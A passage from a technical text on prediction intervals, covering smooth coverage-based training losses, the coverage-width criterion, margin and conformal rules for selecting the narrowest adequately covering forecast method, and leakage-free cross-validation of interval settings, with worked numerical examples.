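Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. LUBE can't use this method. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (Pearce, Zaki and colleagues, 2018) kept LUBE's aim of narrow intervals with enough coverage but made the loss smooth.

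To do this, they count each case as a partial hit, with a value close to 1 if the outcome is well inside the interval, about one half if it is at a bound and close to 0 if it is well outside. With their default setting and outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an outcome 0.01 inside a bound counts as 0.83 of a hit and an outcome 0.01 outside it counts as 0.17. Moving a bound slightly therefore changes the measured coverage slightly, which provides a gradient for training the network.

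Simhavev, Katz and Rokach (2020), in *PIVEN*, use a loss of the same kind:

(mean width of the intervals that contain the outcome) + λ√n × (shortfall in coverage)².

Here n is the number of cases in each training batch, and coverage above the target incurs no penalty. The width term leaves out intervals that miss the outcome, because narrowing them would only move them further from it. This also removes the advantage of Pinson and Tastu's random forecaster. Its single points never contain the outcome, so they drop out of the average, and its remaining intervals have a width of 1, compared with 0.966 for the equal-tailed interval.

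However, it doesn't stop a network from reducing its coverage of difficult cases. In the example of quiet and noisy days, shifting coverage to the quiet days reduced the ordinary mean width from 6.58 to 6.27. The mean width falls further, to 6.13, if we count only the intervals that contain the outcome, because most of the intervals left out are wide.

The squared penalty also leads to coverage slightly below the target, because a very small shortfall, once squared, adds less to the loss than the narrower intervals remove. Suppose λ is 15, a batch has 100 cases, the target is 95%, and errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the scale of the outcomes. The loss is then lowest at a coverage of about 94%, or about 91% if the standard deviation is 1. A larger λ reduces the shortfall but does not eliminate it.

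Simhavev and colleagues set λ to 15 in all their experiments, a default they took from Pearce and colleagues. They confirmed on a test curve that lower values give narrower intervals. Using one value for every dataset is convenient, but as the calculation shows, the same λ can lead to different coverage when the outcome is harder to predict.

PIVEN's main change is a third output, v, between 0 and 1, which places a point forecast at v × u + (1 − v) × l. The full loss weights the interval and the error of this forecast equally. Since the point forecast depends on both bounds, cases outside their intervals also contribute to training. Salem, Langseth and Ramampiaro (2020), in *Prediction Intervals*, had already added a squared-error term for a point forecast to Pearce and colleagues' loss, but in PIVEN the forecast can't fall outside the interval.

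On ten standard datasets, PIVEN's 95% intervals were on average 4.5% narrower than those from Pearce and colleagues' loss, and its 70% intervals were 11.2% narrower. All the methods reached the target coverage at 95%, perhaps partly because Simhayev and colleagues averaged the bounds of five networks and then widened the intervals according to how much the networks disagreed. In a test of estimating age from 200 X-ray images of children's hands, PIVEN covered 93% and Pearce and colleagues' loss 90%. The standard error at 95% coverage is about 1.5 percentage points, so only the shortfall for Pearce and colleagues' loss is clearly more than chance. Overfitting to the training images could explain it.

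### A loss close to the interval score

QpiGNN, by Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, produces intervals for points in a network, such as users linked by friendships. Its loss is

(c − (1 − α))² + (mean distance of the misses) + λ × (mean width).

Observations inside the interval add nothing to the second term. Unlike PIVEN's interval loss, this loss has a squared term that penalises coverage above the target as well as below it, and it weights each miss by its distance from the interval. It also puts the weight λ on the width, so a higher λ gives narrower intervals.

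Without the squared term, this would be the interval score in another form. A weight of λ = 0.05 would then give 90% coverage, λ = 0.1 would give 80%, and λ = 0.5 would shrink the interval to a point at the median. When λ is above 0.05, the squared term has to raise coverage back to 90%.

Park and colleagues tested weights of 0.1 and 0.5, then chose a weight for each dataset by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results so far to decide which value to try next. The best weights were between 0.2 and 0.5. Results on two of their datasets, one of Twitch users and one of Wikipedia pages about chameleons, show how much the choice matters at a 90% target.

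| Width weight λ | Twitch: coverage | Twitch: width | Chameleon: coverage | Chameleon: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.54 | 98% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.08 | 51% | 0.03 |
| Chosen for the dataset | 94% | 0.36 | 96% | 0.23 |

Across the ten real datasets, the chosen weights gave coverage of 93% to 100%, so the intervals were wider than the target required. The penalty for this is small because the squared term is only 0.0081 at 99% coverage.

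These figures are also hard to reconcile with the loss. At 98% coverage and a weight of 0.1, moving both bounds inwards by a small distance d would reduce the width term by 0.2d and add only about 0.02d to the distance of the misses. The squared term would fall too. If coverage was similar on the training data, the intervals were not at the minimum of the loss. The networks probably stopped training too early, after 500 passes through the data. In that case coverage also depends on how long the networks train, and a weight that works after 500 passes may not work after 5,000.

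None of these penalties guarantees coverage on new data. Dewolf and colleagues compared several kinds of interval method, including ones that estimate the bounds directly, and found that performance varied a lot between datasets. They recommend conformal prediction as a final step for methods with poor coverage.

### Recent uses of the criterion

Researchers still use the CWC to compare methods. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2026) uses it as the main measure, with η set to 50. On carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the methods' scores ranged from 0.24 to 1,761.85 at a 99% coverage target.

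The worst-scoring method got 239.41 at a 95% target and 20.68 at 90%. All three figures fit a single set of intervals with a mean width of 1.12 times the range of the data and a coverage of 84.3%. The intervals apparently stayed the same, but the higher target made the score 85 times as large. The interval score of unchanged intervals could rise at most tenfold, because the penalty per unit of a miss rises from 20 to 200. A CWC this large clearly indicates too little coverage, but it is a poor guide to how much worse one forecast is than another.

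Yao, Araki and Iwata (2026), in *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis*, use a modified CWC to choose a smoothing parameter. They estimate the shortest interval that contains half the outcomes at each value of a predictor, and apply the method to hormone levels in newborn babies over their first ten days. The smoothing parameter determines how sharply the interval's bounds can bend. For each candidate value, they calculate the criterion on held-out data in cross-validation, then choose the value with the lowest average.

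Their version drops the "1 +", so the score below the target is W × e^(η × shortfall), which removes the jump. They set η to 20 so that a setting with slightly low coverage can still score better if its intervals are much shorter. At a 50% target, intervals that cover 49% have to be 18% narrower than intervals that meet the target to score better. For a normally distributed outcome, lowering coverage from 50% to 49% makes the intervals only about 2% narrower, so falling short of the target rarely improves the score.

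The log of this criterion is the log of the width plus 20 times the shortfall. This is the capped penalty that Askanazi and colleagues considered, with a cap of 20, well above their suggested minimum of 5. An interval of zero width still gets a perfect score, but this matters less when the only choice is how smooth the bounds should be. Yao and colleagues' simulations don't show how well the criterion works for choosing the smoothness, because they knew the true intervals and reported the results for every candidate value.

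### A comparison of calibration measures

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025, provides the strongest recent support for the CWC. It compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, and the measures often gave conflicting results. For nearly every real dataset and method of adjusting the forecasts, at least one measure improved while another worsened.

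To find out which measures to trust, they simulated perfectly calibrated forecasts and then distorted them. A measure passed if the distortion made its value at least 3% worse. In the hardest test, they multiplied the forecast means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9, and repeated this 100 times. The CWC passed most consistently. Except for the logarithmic score, most proper scores, including the interval score, did much worse.

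The 3% threshold favours measures that react strongly. In one of the simpler tests, Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9. For a normally distributed outcome, this lowers the coverage of 90% intervals to 86.1%. The expected interval score is flat near the target and rises by only 1.5%, too little to pass the test, while the CWC becomes about seven times as large. The CWC is therefore much better at detecting low coverage, but counting the outcomes that fall inside the intervals would also detect it, without an exponential.

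Another test multiplied every forecast mean by 0.9, and some proper scores improved. Wibbeke and colleagues treat this as a mistake, but the improvement may have been real. In the simulation, each forecast is the true value plus a random error, so multiplying it by 0.9 also shrinks the random error by 10%. The mean squared error then falls whenever the true value is less than about 4.4 standard deviations from zero, even though the forecasts are no longer calibrated.

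Wibbeke and colleagues themselves recommend a different measure, the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which groups cases by their stated standard deviation and compares it with the actual size of the errors in each group. They prefer it because the CWC depends on the choice of η, checks only one target coverage at a time, and can miss local faults that cancel out on average. But the ENCE needs a stated standard deviation, so it can't score a forecast that gives only two bounds. Their tests didn't include a forecaster who deliberately exploits the CWC, so its good results don't answer Pinson and Tastu's objection.

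## Picking the narrowest method when coverage is only estimated

An organiser who wants the narrowest method with 90% coverage doesn't know any method's true coverage. The validation data show only how many intervals contained the outcome, so a method whose true coverage is below 90% can reach the target by luck.

Suppose the organiser has 200 independent validation forecasts and accepts any method with at least 180 hits. A method with true coverage of 88% passes about 23% of the time. If 50 such candidates hit and miss independently of each other, about 11 pass on average, and the chance that none passes is roughly three in a million.

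Picking the narrowest method that passes the check makes this worse, because methods with lower coverage tend to have narrower intervals. If the errors are normal, an 88% interval is 5.5% narrower than a 90% interval from the same forecasts, so the chosen method is likely to be one that should have failed. A method with 85% coverage passes only 2.5% of the time, but with 50 such methods there is a 72% chance that at least one passes, and its intervals are 12.5% narrower than they should be. The check also rejects a method with exactly 90% coverage 44% of the time.

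Real candidates are rarely independent. Fifty settings of one model, scored on the same days, miss many of the same outcomes. If all 50 always hit and missed together, the chance that an 88% method passes would be 23%, the same as for a single candidate. The right correction therefore depends on both the number of candidates and how much their misses overlap.

### A margin for all candidates at once

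*Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling* (Lam and Zhang, 2022) explains why checking measured coverage against the target with no safety margin is risky, even for one method. By the central limit theorem, true coverage is below measured coverage about half the time, so a method that only just reaches 90% on validation data has a roughly even chance of having true coverage below 90%.

The remedy they use comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, who require measured coverage to exceed the target by a margin. Their candidates are neural networks trained to minimise squared width plus λ times the squared distance of a miss. A larger λ gives wider intervals and more coverage, but nobody knows in advance which λ gives 95%, so they train networks with many values and choose between them as follows:

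1. Measure each candidate's coverage on validation data, along with the covariance between every two candidates' hits.
2. Simulate errors in the measured coverages from a joint normal distribution with these covariances. Divide each error by that candidate's standard error, and record the largest result in each simulation.
3. Find the value q that this maximum stays below in 90% of the simulations.
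4. Keep the candidates whose measured coverage is at least 1−α plus q times their own standard error.
5. Choose the one with the smallest mean width.

For a single candidate, q is 1.28. For 50 candidates, it is about 2.86 if they are independent and 1.28 if they always hit and miss together, so the margin depends on how much their hits and misses overlap. With 200 validation forecasts and a 90% target, a single candidate needs 185 hits, and each of 50 independent candidates needs 190. Requiring 190 hits reduces the chance that any of the fifty methods with 88% coverage passes from near certainty to about 3%.

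The margin makes intervals wider. To have about an even chance of reaching 190 hits, a method needs true coverage of about 95%, and with normal errors its intervals are 19% wider than exact 90% intervals. Increasing the validation data to 2,000 forecasts lowers the threshold to about 91.8% and the extra width to about 6%.

### What the margin guarantees

The margin is meant to ensure that the chosen method's true coverage meets the target for about 90% of possible validation samples. Split conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee, because its 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, and coverage may be lower for any particular sample. An organiser can also use the same validation data to pick one method for 50% coverage, another for 80% and a third for 95% without increasing the margin.

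Like the conformal guarantee, this one concerns only average coverage. It also assumes independent observations, so it doesn't apply directly to hourly demand. If no candidate's coverage clearly exceeds the target, none will pass.

The formal theorem is much less informative than the aim suggests. It subtracts from the 90% an error term equal to an unspecified constant times

(log⁷(m·n) / (n·α))^(1/6),

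where m is the number of candidates and n the number of validation cases (for targets above 50%, with α taken at the highest target). With 50 candidates, 350 cases and a 95% target, this expression is about 8.9. Unless the constant is below about 0.1, the theorem then guarantees nothing. The logarithm does show that the number of candidates matters little in very large samples, but the case for the method at ordinary sample sizes rests on experiments.

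Lam and Zhang also prove that, with high probability, the chosen method is almost as narrow as the narrowest candidate whose true coverage exceeds the target by a small amount. That comparison excludes candidates whose true coverage exactly equals the target, and the margin usually rules them out.

### Results with and without the margin

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on three synthetic and five real datasets with a 95% target, repeating each experiment 50 times. For the synthetic data they used 350 validation cases and 3,000 test cases. The table gives the mean width and the share of trials in which test coverage reached 95%. That share should be at least 90%. The last two columns show a variant that requires the same margin from every candidate, regardless of its standard error.

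| Dataset | No margin: trials reaching 95% | No margin: width | Own margin: trials reaching 95% | Own margin: width | Common margin: trials reaching 95% | Common margin: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 0% | 0.221 | 100% | 0.296 | 100% | 0.296 |
| Synthetic 2 | 74% | 1.630 | 100% | 1.921 | 100% | 2.557 |
| Synthetic 3 | 4% | 1.991 | 100% | 2.176 | 100% | 3.155 |
| Boston | 58% | 1.837 | 90% | 2.477 | 96% | 2.692 |
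| Concrete | 28% | 1.607 | 86% | 2.375 | 96% | 2.643 |
| Energy | 44% | 0.234 | 62% | 0.398 | 100% | 0.561 |
| Wine | 0% | 1.817 | 74% | 2.155 | 98% | 2.648 |
| Yacht | 80% | 0.154 | 92% | 0.217 | 100% | 0.299 |

Without a margin, the chosen intervals fell below 95% coverage far too often on every dataset. On two datasets they never reached 95% in 50 trials, whereas a single method would reach it about half the time. This is expected, because the rule picks the narrowest of many methods. Adding the margin fixed the problem on the synthetic data but made the intervals 9% to 34% wider.

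On the real data, each candidate's own margin was too small three times out of five, possibly because the normal approximation is inaccurate when there are few misses. A candidate with no misses on the validation set has an estimated standard error of zero, so its margin is zero too. This can easily happen by luck with fewer than 50 validation cases, as in the Yacht data. The common margin doesn't have this fault, and it reached the required 90% of trials everywhere, but its intervals were up to 45% wider than those chosen with individual margins.

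Small test sets also make these figures harder to interpret. The Yacht test set has about 62 cases, so a method with true coverage of 97% would reach 95% coverage on it in only about 88% of trials. On the smaller datasets, reaching 95% in somewhat fewer than 90% of trials therefore doesn't prove that true coverage was too low.

The margin matters more when the organiser makes more choices. Chen and colleagues also chose intervals for 19 coverage targets from 50% to 95% and counted the trials in which all 19 intervals reached their targets. Without a margin, this happened in at most 28% of trials on any dataset. With individual margins, it happened in 100% of trials on the synthetic data and 72% to 96% on the real data.

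Selecting safely among candidates helps only if some of them are good, and other methods sometimes did better than the margin rules. On the Boston data, CV+, a conformal method that uses cross-validation, reached 95% coverage in 96% of trials with a mean width of 1.538, much narrower than the intervals from either margin rule. On the third synthetic dataset, however, its intervals were 62% wider than those chosen with individual margins.

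### Choosing by width, then recalibrating

An organiser can also select a model without accounting for the effect on coverage, then correct the coverage afterwards. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, start with models that have each been calibrated to 90% coverage by conformal prediction on the same n cases. The simplest rule, which they take from Yang and Kuchibhotla, picks the model with the narrowest intervals and uses those intervals unchanged. Each model has the coverage guarantee on its own, but the selected model may not, because it tends to be one whose errors on the calibration cases happened to be small.

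For independent data, Yang and Kuchibhotla bound the loss. With m models, coverage is at least

1 − α − [√(½ ln(2m)) + ⅓ − (1−α)/√n] / √n.

For 50 models and 200 calibration cases, this floor is 77%. Actual coverage may be much higher, since the bound covers the worst case. Calibrating every model to a higher target can raise the floor to 90%, but with 200 cases the target would have to exceed 100%, so the intervals become infinite. With 2,000 cases, the target would be about 94%. Liang and colleagues find this version highly conservative, with intervals that are often extremely wide.

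Splitting the calibration data works better. The organiser picks the narrowest model on one part, then recomputes its error threshold using only the other part. The cases in the second part had no influence on the choice, so the ordinary conformal coverage guarantee holds however many models were compared, even if a bad choice makes the intervals wider than necessary.

Splitting leaves fewer cases for each step. If 200 cases are split in half, the new half-width is the 91st smallest of 100 errors, and true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across samples. An organiser who wants 90% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, as with the margin, has to take the 95th smallest error, which gives average coverage of 94%. The margin rule on all 200 cases required 95% measured coverage when the 50 candidates were independent, but only 92.5% when they all hit and missed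 the same cases. Splitting is therefore more attractive than the margin only when the candidates are many and varied.

Liang and colleagues propose avoiding the split by using full conformal prediction, which tries possible values of the new outcome. For each value, the procedure adds the new case to the calibration data as if that value were its true outcome, then selects a model using all n+1 cases. It keeps the value if the new case's error isn't unusually large among the n+1 errors. Because the selection treats the new case like the old ones, the ranking argument still holds. The guarantee needs only exchangeability, and in their simulations and a real example the intervals were narrower than those from existing methods.

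### Choosing a different method for each case

So far the organiser has picked one method for all future cases. Using whichever method gives the narrowest interval for each new case can greatly reduce coverage, even if every method's true coverage is known exactly.

*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) gives a small example with a label that is always 1. Each of several methods usually returns both labels, 0 and 1, but returns only the wrong label, 0, on its own separate 2% of cases, so each has 98% coverage. With five methods, a rule that picks a single-label set whenever any method returns one misses in 10% of cases, because it picks the wrong set every time any method errs. One remedy is to calibrate a set that lies inside all the others, so that whichever set the rule returns covers at least as often as the inner one.

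*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) reduces the coverage lost through selection by choosing partly at random. Suppose there are ten methods and the final target is 90%. If the rule always takes the smallest set, each method needs 99% coverage, since the ten miss rates can add up. If it picks at random among the five smallest, each method has at most a one in five chance of being selected, which is twice its equal share. The miss rate can then at most double, so 95% coverage for each method is enough.

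This gives narrower intervals only if the methods differ enough from case to case. With normal errors, a 95% interval is 19% wider than a 90% one, so choosing at random among the five narrowest has to cut the mean width by more than 16% to give a net reduction. Always taking the narrowest has to cut it by more than 36%. If one method is usually best, choosing it once and recalibrating it probably gives narrower intervals.

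### Certified, possible and excluded methods

All these rules pick a single method, even when the data can't separate the leading candidates. In *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, Li and Zhu (2026) instead report every method that could still be the narrowest feasible one, and update the list after each forecast. They object to rules that drop methods with significantly low coverage and pick the narrowest of the rest, because failing to show that a method is infeasible isn't evidence that it's feasible.

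For each method they compute a range for its miss rate. The rate in question is the average, over all forecasts so far, of the probability of a miss given what was known when the forecast was made. The ranges hold for all methods and at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ, so the organiser can look at the results every day and stop whenever convenient. Each method then falls into one of these groups:

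- It is excluded if its whole range lies above the tolerated miss rate.
- It is certified if its whole range lies at or below that rate.
- Otherwise it is possibly feasible, and the data don't yet settle the matter.

The organiser finds the narrowest certified method, then keeps it and every possibly feasible method that is no wider. For example, five methods might compete to forecast demand with a 90% coverage target, where each method's range extends two percentage points either side of its observed miss rate.

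| Method | Observed misses | Range | Status | Mean width (MW) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 11% to 15% | Excluded | 900 | No |
| B | 10.5% | 8.5% to 12.5% | Possibly feasible | 1,000 | Yes |
| C | 7% | 5% to 9% | Certified | 1,100 | Yes |
| D | 9.5% | 7.5% to 11.5% | Possibly feasible | 1,150 | No |
| E | 5% | 3% to 7% | Certified | 1,300 | No |

D can't be the best choice, though it may well be feasible, because C is certified and narrower. B has to stay because it would beat C if B's true miss rate were 10% or less. The rule that Li and Zhu object to would have chosen B. If nothing were certified, every method except A would stay.

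With probability at least 1−δ, the list always contains the narrowest truly feasible method, if one exists, even when the series is not stable or exchangeable. But the list may also contain infeasible methods, so picking the narrowest method on it would bring back the selection effect. An operator who has to use one method today is safer with the narrowest certified one, C, which is close to what the margin rule would choose.

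The organiser can set separate limits for seasons, groups or forecast horizons, and a method must then meet all of them to be certified. If a season has no data yet, no method can be certified, but the missing data doesn't exclude any method either. The procedure also works when methods are ranked by a loss that depends on the outcome, such as the interval score, with coverage still as a constraint. The ranking is then uncertain too, so the organiser needs further confidence bounds on the differences between methods.

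Forecasts made several steps ahead take more data to check. For a horizon of h steps, Li and Zhu divide the forecasts into h separate streams, so that each outcome is known before the next forecast in its stream is made, and add up the streams' margins. For hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead, this makes the range about five times as wide (√24), so the same precision takes roughly 24 times as much data.

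### Simulations and real series

Li and Zhu ran 1,000 simulations, each with 3,000 forecasts of a series with changing volatility. The target coverage was 95%, and δ was 10% or 25%. Of the six methods, two gave intervals that were too narrow, two gave intervals that were too wide, and two gave intervals of the right width, though one of these was off-centre.

In the stable version, the list contained the correct method at every step in all 1,000 runs. That is far more often than the guaranteed 90% or 75%, which suggests that the ranges are wider than necessary. At δ = 10%, the margin averaged 3.6 points after 750 forecasts and 1.9 after 2,250. The 1.9-point margin is about four times the standard error of a 5% miss rate, and much of it comes from allowing for six methods and constant inspection. The narrower of the two methods that were too wide also usually stayed on the list, because the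 correct one was almost never certified.

In two other versions, the true errors grew, either suddenly after forecast 400 or gradually. The best method changed from the one with the original width to the wider ones, and the current best stayed on the list throughout in at least 99.9% of runs. After such changes, a comparison procedure that ranks methods by rescaled interval scores tended to take longer to drop those with too little coverage.

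When coverage is averaged over the whole past, a recent drop can go unnoticed. In the gradual version, one of the wider methods has enough coverage until about forecast 1,500 and too little after that. It still counts as feasible for some time because its earlier surplus of coverage offsets the new misses. A user who needs 95% coverage next week would also want a minimum for coverage over recent forecasts.

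The real data were French electricity prices, electricity load, temperature and wind farm output. For each series, Li and Zhu combined three neural networks with six conformal methods and evaluated them on the final tenth of the data. Conformalized quantile regression, which adjusts estimated quantiles to reach the target coverage, often had high coverage but was dropped from the list because a narrower method was certified. With one of the networks on the load data, it was excluded for low coverage instead. Some methods were dropped but returned when their mean width fell below that of the narrowest certified method.

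On the wind data, with two of the three networks, no method was certified until near the end of a test period of about 1,390 hours. Split conformal prediction, which had the widest intervals, was certified first and stayed on the list until a narrower method was certified. These examples show how the lists behave, but they can't show whether the lists were right, because nobody knows the true best method on real data.

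### A method exactly on the boundary

In the stable simulation, the method with a miss rate of exactly 5% was certified in only 0.1% of runs. More data would hardly have helped. Li and Zhu prove that if a procedure wrongly certifies infeasible methods with probability at most δ, it also certifies a method exactly on the limit with probability at most δ, however much data it uses.

The proof uses an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The interval from 0 to ½ misses with probability p, and the interval from 0 to 1 never misses. The narrow interval is the better choice if p is at or below the limit; otherwise the wide one is. After any fixed number of forecasts, the chance that the procedure has certified the narrow interval is a polynomial in p, so it is continuous. Since this chance is at most δ for every p just above the limit, it is also at most δ at the limit itself,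 however many forecasts are made.

Just below the limit, certification is possible but slow. Suppose the limit is 10% misses and a method's true rate is 9%. A one-sided test at the 5% level certifies the method if its observed rate is at least 1.645 standard errors below 10%. For even odds of success, that distance has to equal one point:

1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9/n) = 0.01, so n ≈ 2,400.

Collecting 2,400 daily forecasts takes more than six years, and the calculation assumes that they are independent. In the New England example, dependence made a year of hourly data about as informative as 330 independent hours, so collecting the equivalent of 2,400 independent forecasts would take about seven years. Li and Zhu's lower bound for any valid procedure is about 1,450 forecasts for the same odds, so a better test can't shorten the wait very much. Halving the gap to half a point roughly quadruples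 the number of forecasts needed.

The closer a method's coverage is to the required level, the harder the method is to certify, and good methods aim for exactly that level. A forecaster who minimises width under a 90% constraint will try to cover exactly 90%, and some adaptive conformal methods steer their long-run miss rate towards the target.

Li and Zhu suggest agreeing on a tolerance before the evaluation starts. If the target is 10% misses and the tolerance is one percentage point, the data need to show only that a method misses at most 11%. A method that misses exactly 10% will then be certified, given enough forecasts. By the same rough calculation, an even chance of certification takes about 2,650 independent forecasts, or about 710 with a tolerance of two points.

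The tolerance gives up some of the coverage the user asked for. A method with 89% coverage is now feasible, and with normal errors its intervals are 2.8% narrower than those of an equally accurate 90% method, so it wins. For an operator with hourly forecasts, that means about 88 extra misses a year. Methods at the new limit are still difficult to assess, since one with exactly 11% misses is as hard to certify as one with 10% was before. The organiser also has to fix the tolerance in advance, because otherwise they could easily choose one that lets a favourite pass.

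A user who can't accept 89% coverage can keep the limit at 10% misses and ask forecasters to aim for 91% coverage. This creates the same one-point gap, but makes the intervals about 3% wider instead of allowing extra misses.

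## Choosing interval settings by cross-validation

Forecasters often compare versions of one method that differ only in a setting, such as how many past errors the method uses. Such a setting is called an interval hyper-parameter. Theory rarely gives its best value, so forecasters choose a performance measure, try several values on validation data, and keep the one that does best on that measure.

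### What the settings change

A forecaster who recomputes a split conformal interval every hour has to choose how many recent errors to include. A short window reacts quickly when demand becomes harder to predict, but its quantile depends on few errors. If the errors are exchangeable, average coverage is 90% with either 19 or 199 errors, but the true coverage of any one interval has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points with 19 errors and 2.1 with 199. With normal errors, intervals based on 19 errors are also about 5% wider on average than those based on 199.

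**Neighbourhood size.** Some methods use errors from similar past cases instead of recent ones. A small neighbourhood contains only close matches, but its error quantile is noisy, as with a short window. A large neighbourhood gives stable widths, but they hardly differ between easy and hard cases.

**Learning rate.** Adaptive conformal methods adjust their target miss rate after every outcome. The usual update adds the learning rate times (0.1 − miss) to the target, where "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. At a rate of 0.005, the value in *conformalForecast*, one miss lowers the target from 10% to 9.55%, and a hit raises it by 0.05 percentage points. At 0.05, one miss lowers it from 10% to 5.5%, and three in a row take it below zero, where the interval becomes infinite. Han and Lin (2026) avoid this in *State-Matched Sequence Conformal Prediction* by keeping the target between 0.1% and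 30%.

**Width multiplier.** This scales every interval by the same factor.

Increasing the multiplier directly widens the intervals and raises their coverage. The other settings have less effect on average coverage because the method recalibrates the intervals whatever values are chosen. They mainly change how wide the intervals are and where.

### Folds for independent cases

With independent data, such as recovery times of unrelated patients, the forecaster can use k-fold cross-validation. With 1,000 cases and five folds, it works like this:

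1. Set aside test data, in addition to the 1,000 cases.
2. Divide the 1,000 cases at random into five folds of 200.
3. Leave out one fold. Use 500 of the other 800 cases to fit the model and 300 to calibrate the intervals, once for each candidate setting.
4. Issue intervals for the 200 cases left out, and record each hit or miss, width and interval score.
5. Repeat until every fold has been left out once, then average the 1,000 records for each setting.
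6. Choose a setting by a criterion fixed in advance, and rebuild the intervals from all 1,000 cases.
7. Measure coverage, width and score on the test data.

The forecaster has to redo the calibration for each fold, leaving out the cases in that fold. If the forecaster calibrates once on all 1,000 cases and then scores the folds, the width of each case's interval depends partly on that case itself.

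### Rolling origins for time series

Random folds are a poor choice for hourly demand, because the model could learn from Tuesday and Thursday before "forecasting" Wednesday. The usual alternative is a rolling origin, where the origin is the moment at which the forecaster issues a forecast. With three years of data, the forecaster might keep the third year for testing and use the first two as follows:

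1. Fit the model on the first year.
2. Issue intervals for the following January with every candidate setting, using only errors already known at each origin.
3. Score them when the outcomes are in.
4. Add January to the fitting data, refit, and forecast February.
5. Continue to December, then average the scores for each setting.
6. Fix the best setting and run it once through the third year.

In step 4 the forecaster can also drop the oldest month, so that the fitting window moves instead of growing. The forecaster chooses the length of that window separately from the length of the error window. A model may need two years of data to learn the seasons, while last month's errors are the best guide to next week's.

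The error of a forecast issued at time j for h steps ahead becomes known only at time j + h. At noon today, the newest 24-hour forecast with a known error is therefore the one issued at noon yesterday. *conformalForecast* stores errors separately by horizon to account for this delay.

The fitting data need a gap for the same reason. A 24-hour model learns from pairs of a starting hour and the demand 24 hours later. If validation starts at midnight on 1 May, a program that sorts the pairs by starting hour will put those from 30 April in the fitting data. Their outcomes are the demand on 1 May, which nobody knew when the first validation forecast was due. Leaving out the last 24 starting hours before validation prevents this.

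### Leakage and the final test

Leakage occurs when information from the outcomes used for scoring reaches the model or its intervals. It usually makes the intervals look better than they are.

The most familiar mistake is to calibrate intervals on the data used to fit the model. Suppose a linear regression has 20 coefficients and 100 cases. It overfits, so the standard deviation of its errors is about 11% below that of the true noise on those cases and about 12% above it on new ones. Intervals that contain 90% of the fitting cases then cover only about 81% of new cases.

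Other leaks of future data are harder to notice. A forecaster may rescale a series by its standard deviation over all three years, or fill a missing hour with the average of the hours before and after it.

Choosing by test results is also leakage, even if the choice is only a random seed. Han and Lin trained HopCPT, a method that finds similar past cases with a neural network, with 50 random seeds on the same bike-rental data. Its mean interval score ranged from 344.6 to 652.6. Their own method scored 419.6, and 16 of the 50 seeds beat it. Anyone who picked the best seed after seeing the test scores could have reported 344.6 and ranked HopCPT above Han and Lin's method, although HopCPT was worse on average.

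The final test period matters because the winning setting's validation results are partly luck, as are those of the narrowest method that barely passes a coverage check. If the forecaster changes a setting after seeing the test results, the test period becomes validation data.

### Three ways to choose a setting

Suppose a forecaster wants 90% intervals for demand and has to decide what share of past errors, starting with those from the most similar hours, to use for each interval. These are invented results for 1,000 independent validation hours, in megawatts:

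| Share of past errors used | Coverage | Mean width | Mean penalty | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5% | 960 | 300 | 1,260 |
| 20% | 91.0% | 1,060 | 240 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 92.0% | 1,130 | 270 | 1,400 |
| 100% | 90.1% | 1,180 | 360 | 1,540 |

The 5% setting has the lowest mean interval score. Among the settings that reach 90% coverage, the 20% setting has the narrowest intervals. The 100% setting, which does not use similarity, has coverage closest to 90%.

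The 5% setting scores better than the 20% setting because its intervals are 100 MW narrower and its penalty is only 60 MW higher. Under a coverage constraint, narrower intervals can't make up for low coverage, so a shortfall of 1.5 points is enough to exclude the 5% setting. With 1,000 hours, that shortfall is about 1.6 standard errors, so the true coverage could well be 90%. A forecaster who has promised 90% coverage may still prefer the 20% setting, since its score is only 40 MW worse.

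Closeness to the target coverage is the weakest criterion here. It ignores width and the size of the misses, so the constant-width band ranks first even though it is 23% wider than the 5% setting and its average miss is 182 MW instead of 130 MW. The ranking may also be luck, since coverages of 90.1% and 91.0% differ by less than one standard error.

Choosing the setting whose coverage is closest to the target makes more sense when the only setting is a width multiplier. Coverage then rises with the multiplier, so the smallest multiplier that reaches the target also gives about the closest coverage. Choosing by interval score usually leads to a similar multiplier, but it did not for the third-placed M4 entry.

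### Matching past errors by interval score

Han and Lin choose settings by interval score. Their method, SMSCP, uses a small regression to summarise the last few observations before each forecast. For solar radiation, the regression gives the current level and slope. SMSCP then finds the past times with the most similar summaries and applies the usual conformal rank to the errors at those times.

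This leaves two settings to choose: the number of observations in the summary (5, 7, 9, 11 or 13) and the share of past errors to keep (ten values from 5% to 100%). Han and Lin try all 50 combinations on a validation block, select the one with the lowest mean interval score, and use it unchanged for the whole test block.

For hourly bike rentals in 2011 and 2012, the validation block was 2,160 hours and the best-scoring combination was seven observations and 5% of past errors. Since 5% was the smallest share tried, a smaller one might have scored better, which is usually a reason to extend the grid. The table shows test results for 4,169 hours at a 90% target. "Tuned recent errors" keeps the most recent errors instead of the most similar ones, and ECI adjusts its intervals after every outcome.

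| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMSCP | 89.4% | 326.4 | 419.6 |
| HopCPT (average of 50 starts) | 87.0% | 317.5 | 467.7 |
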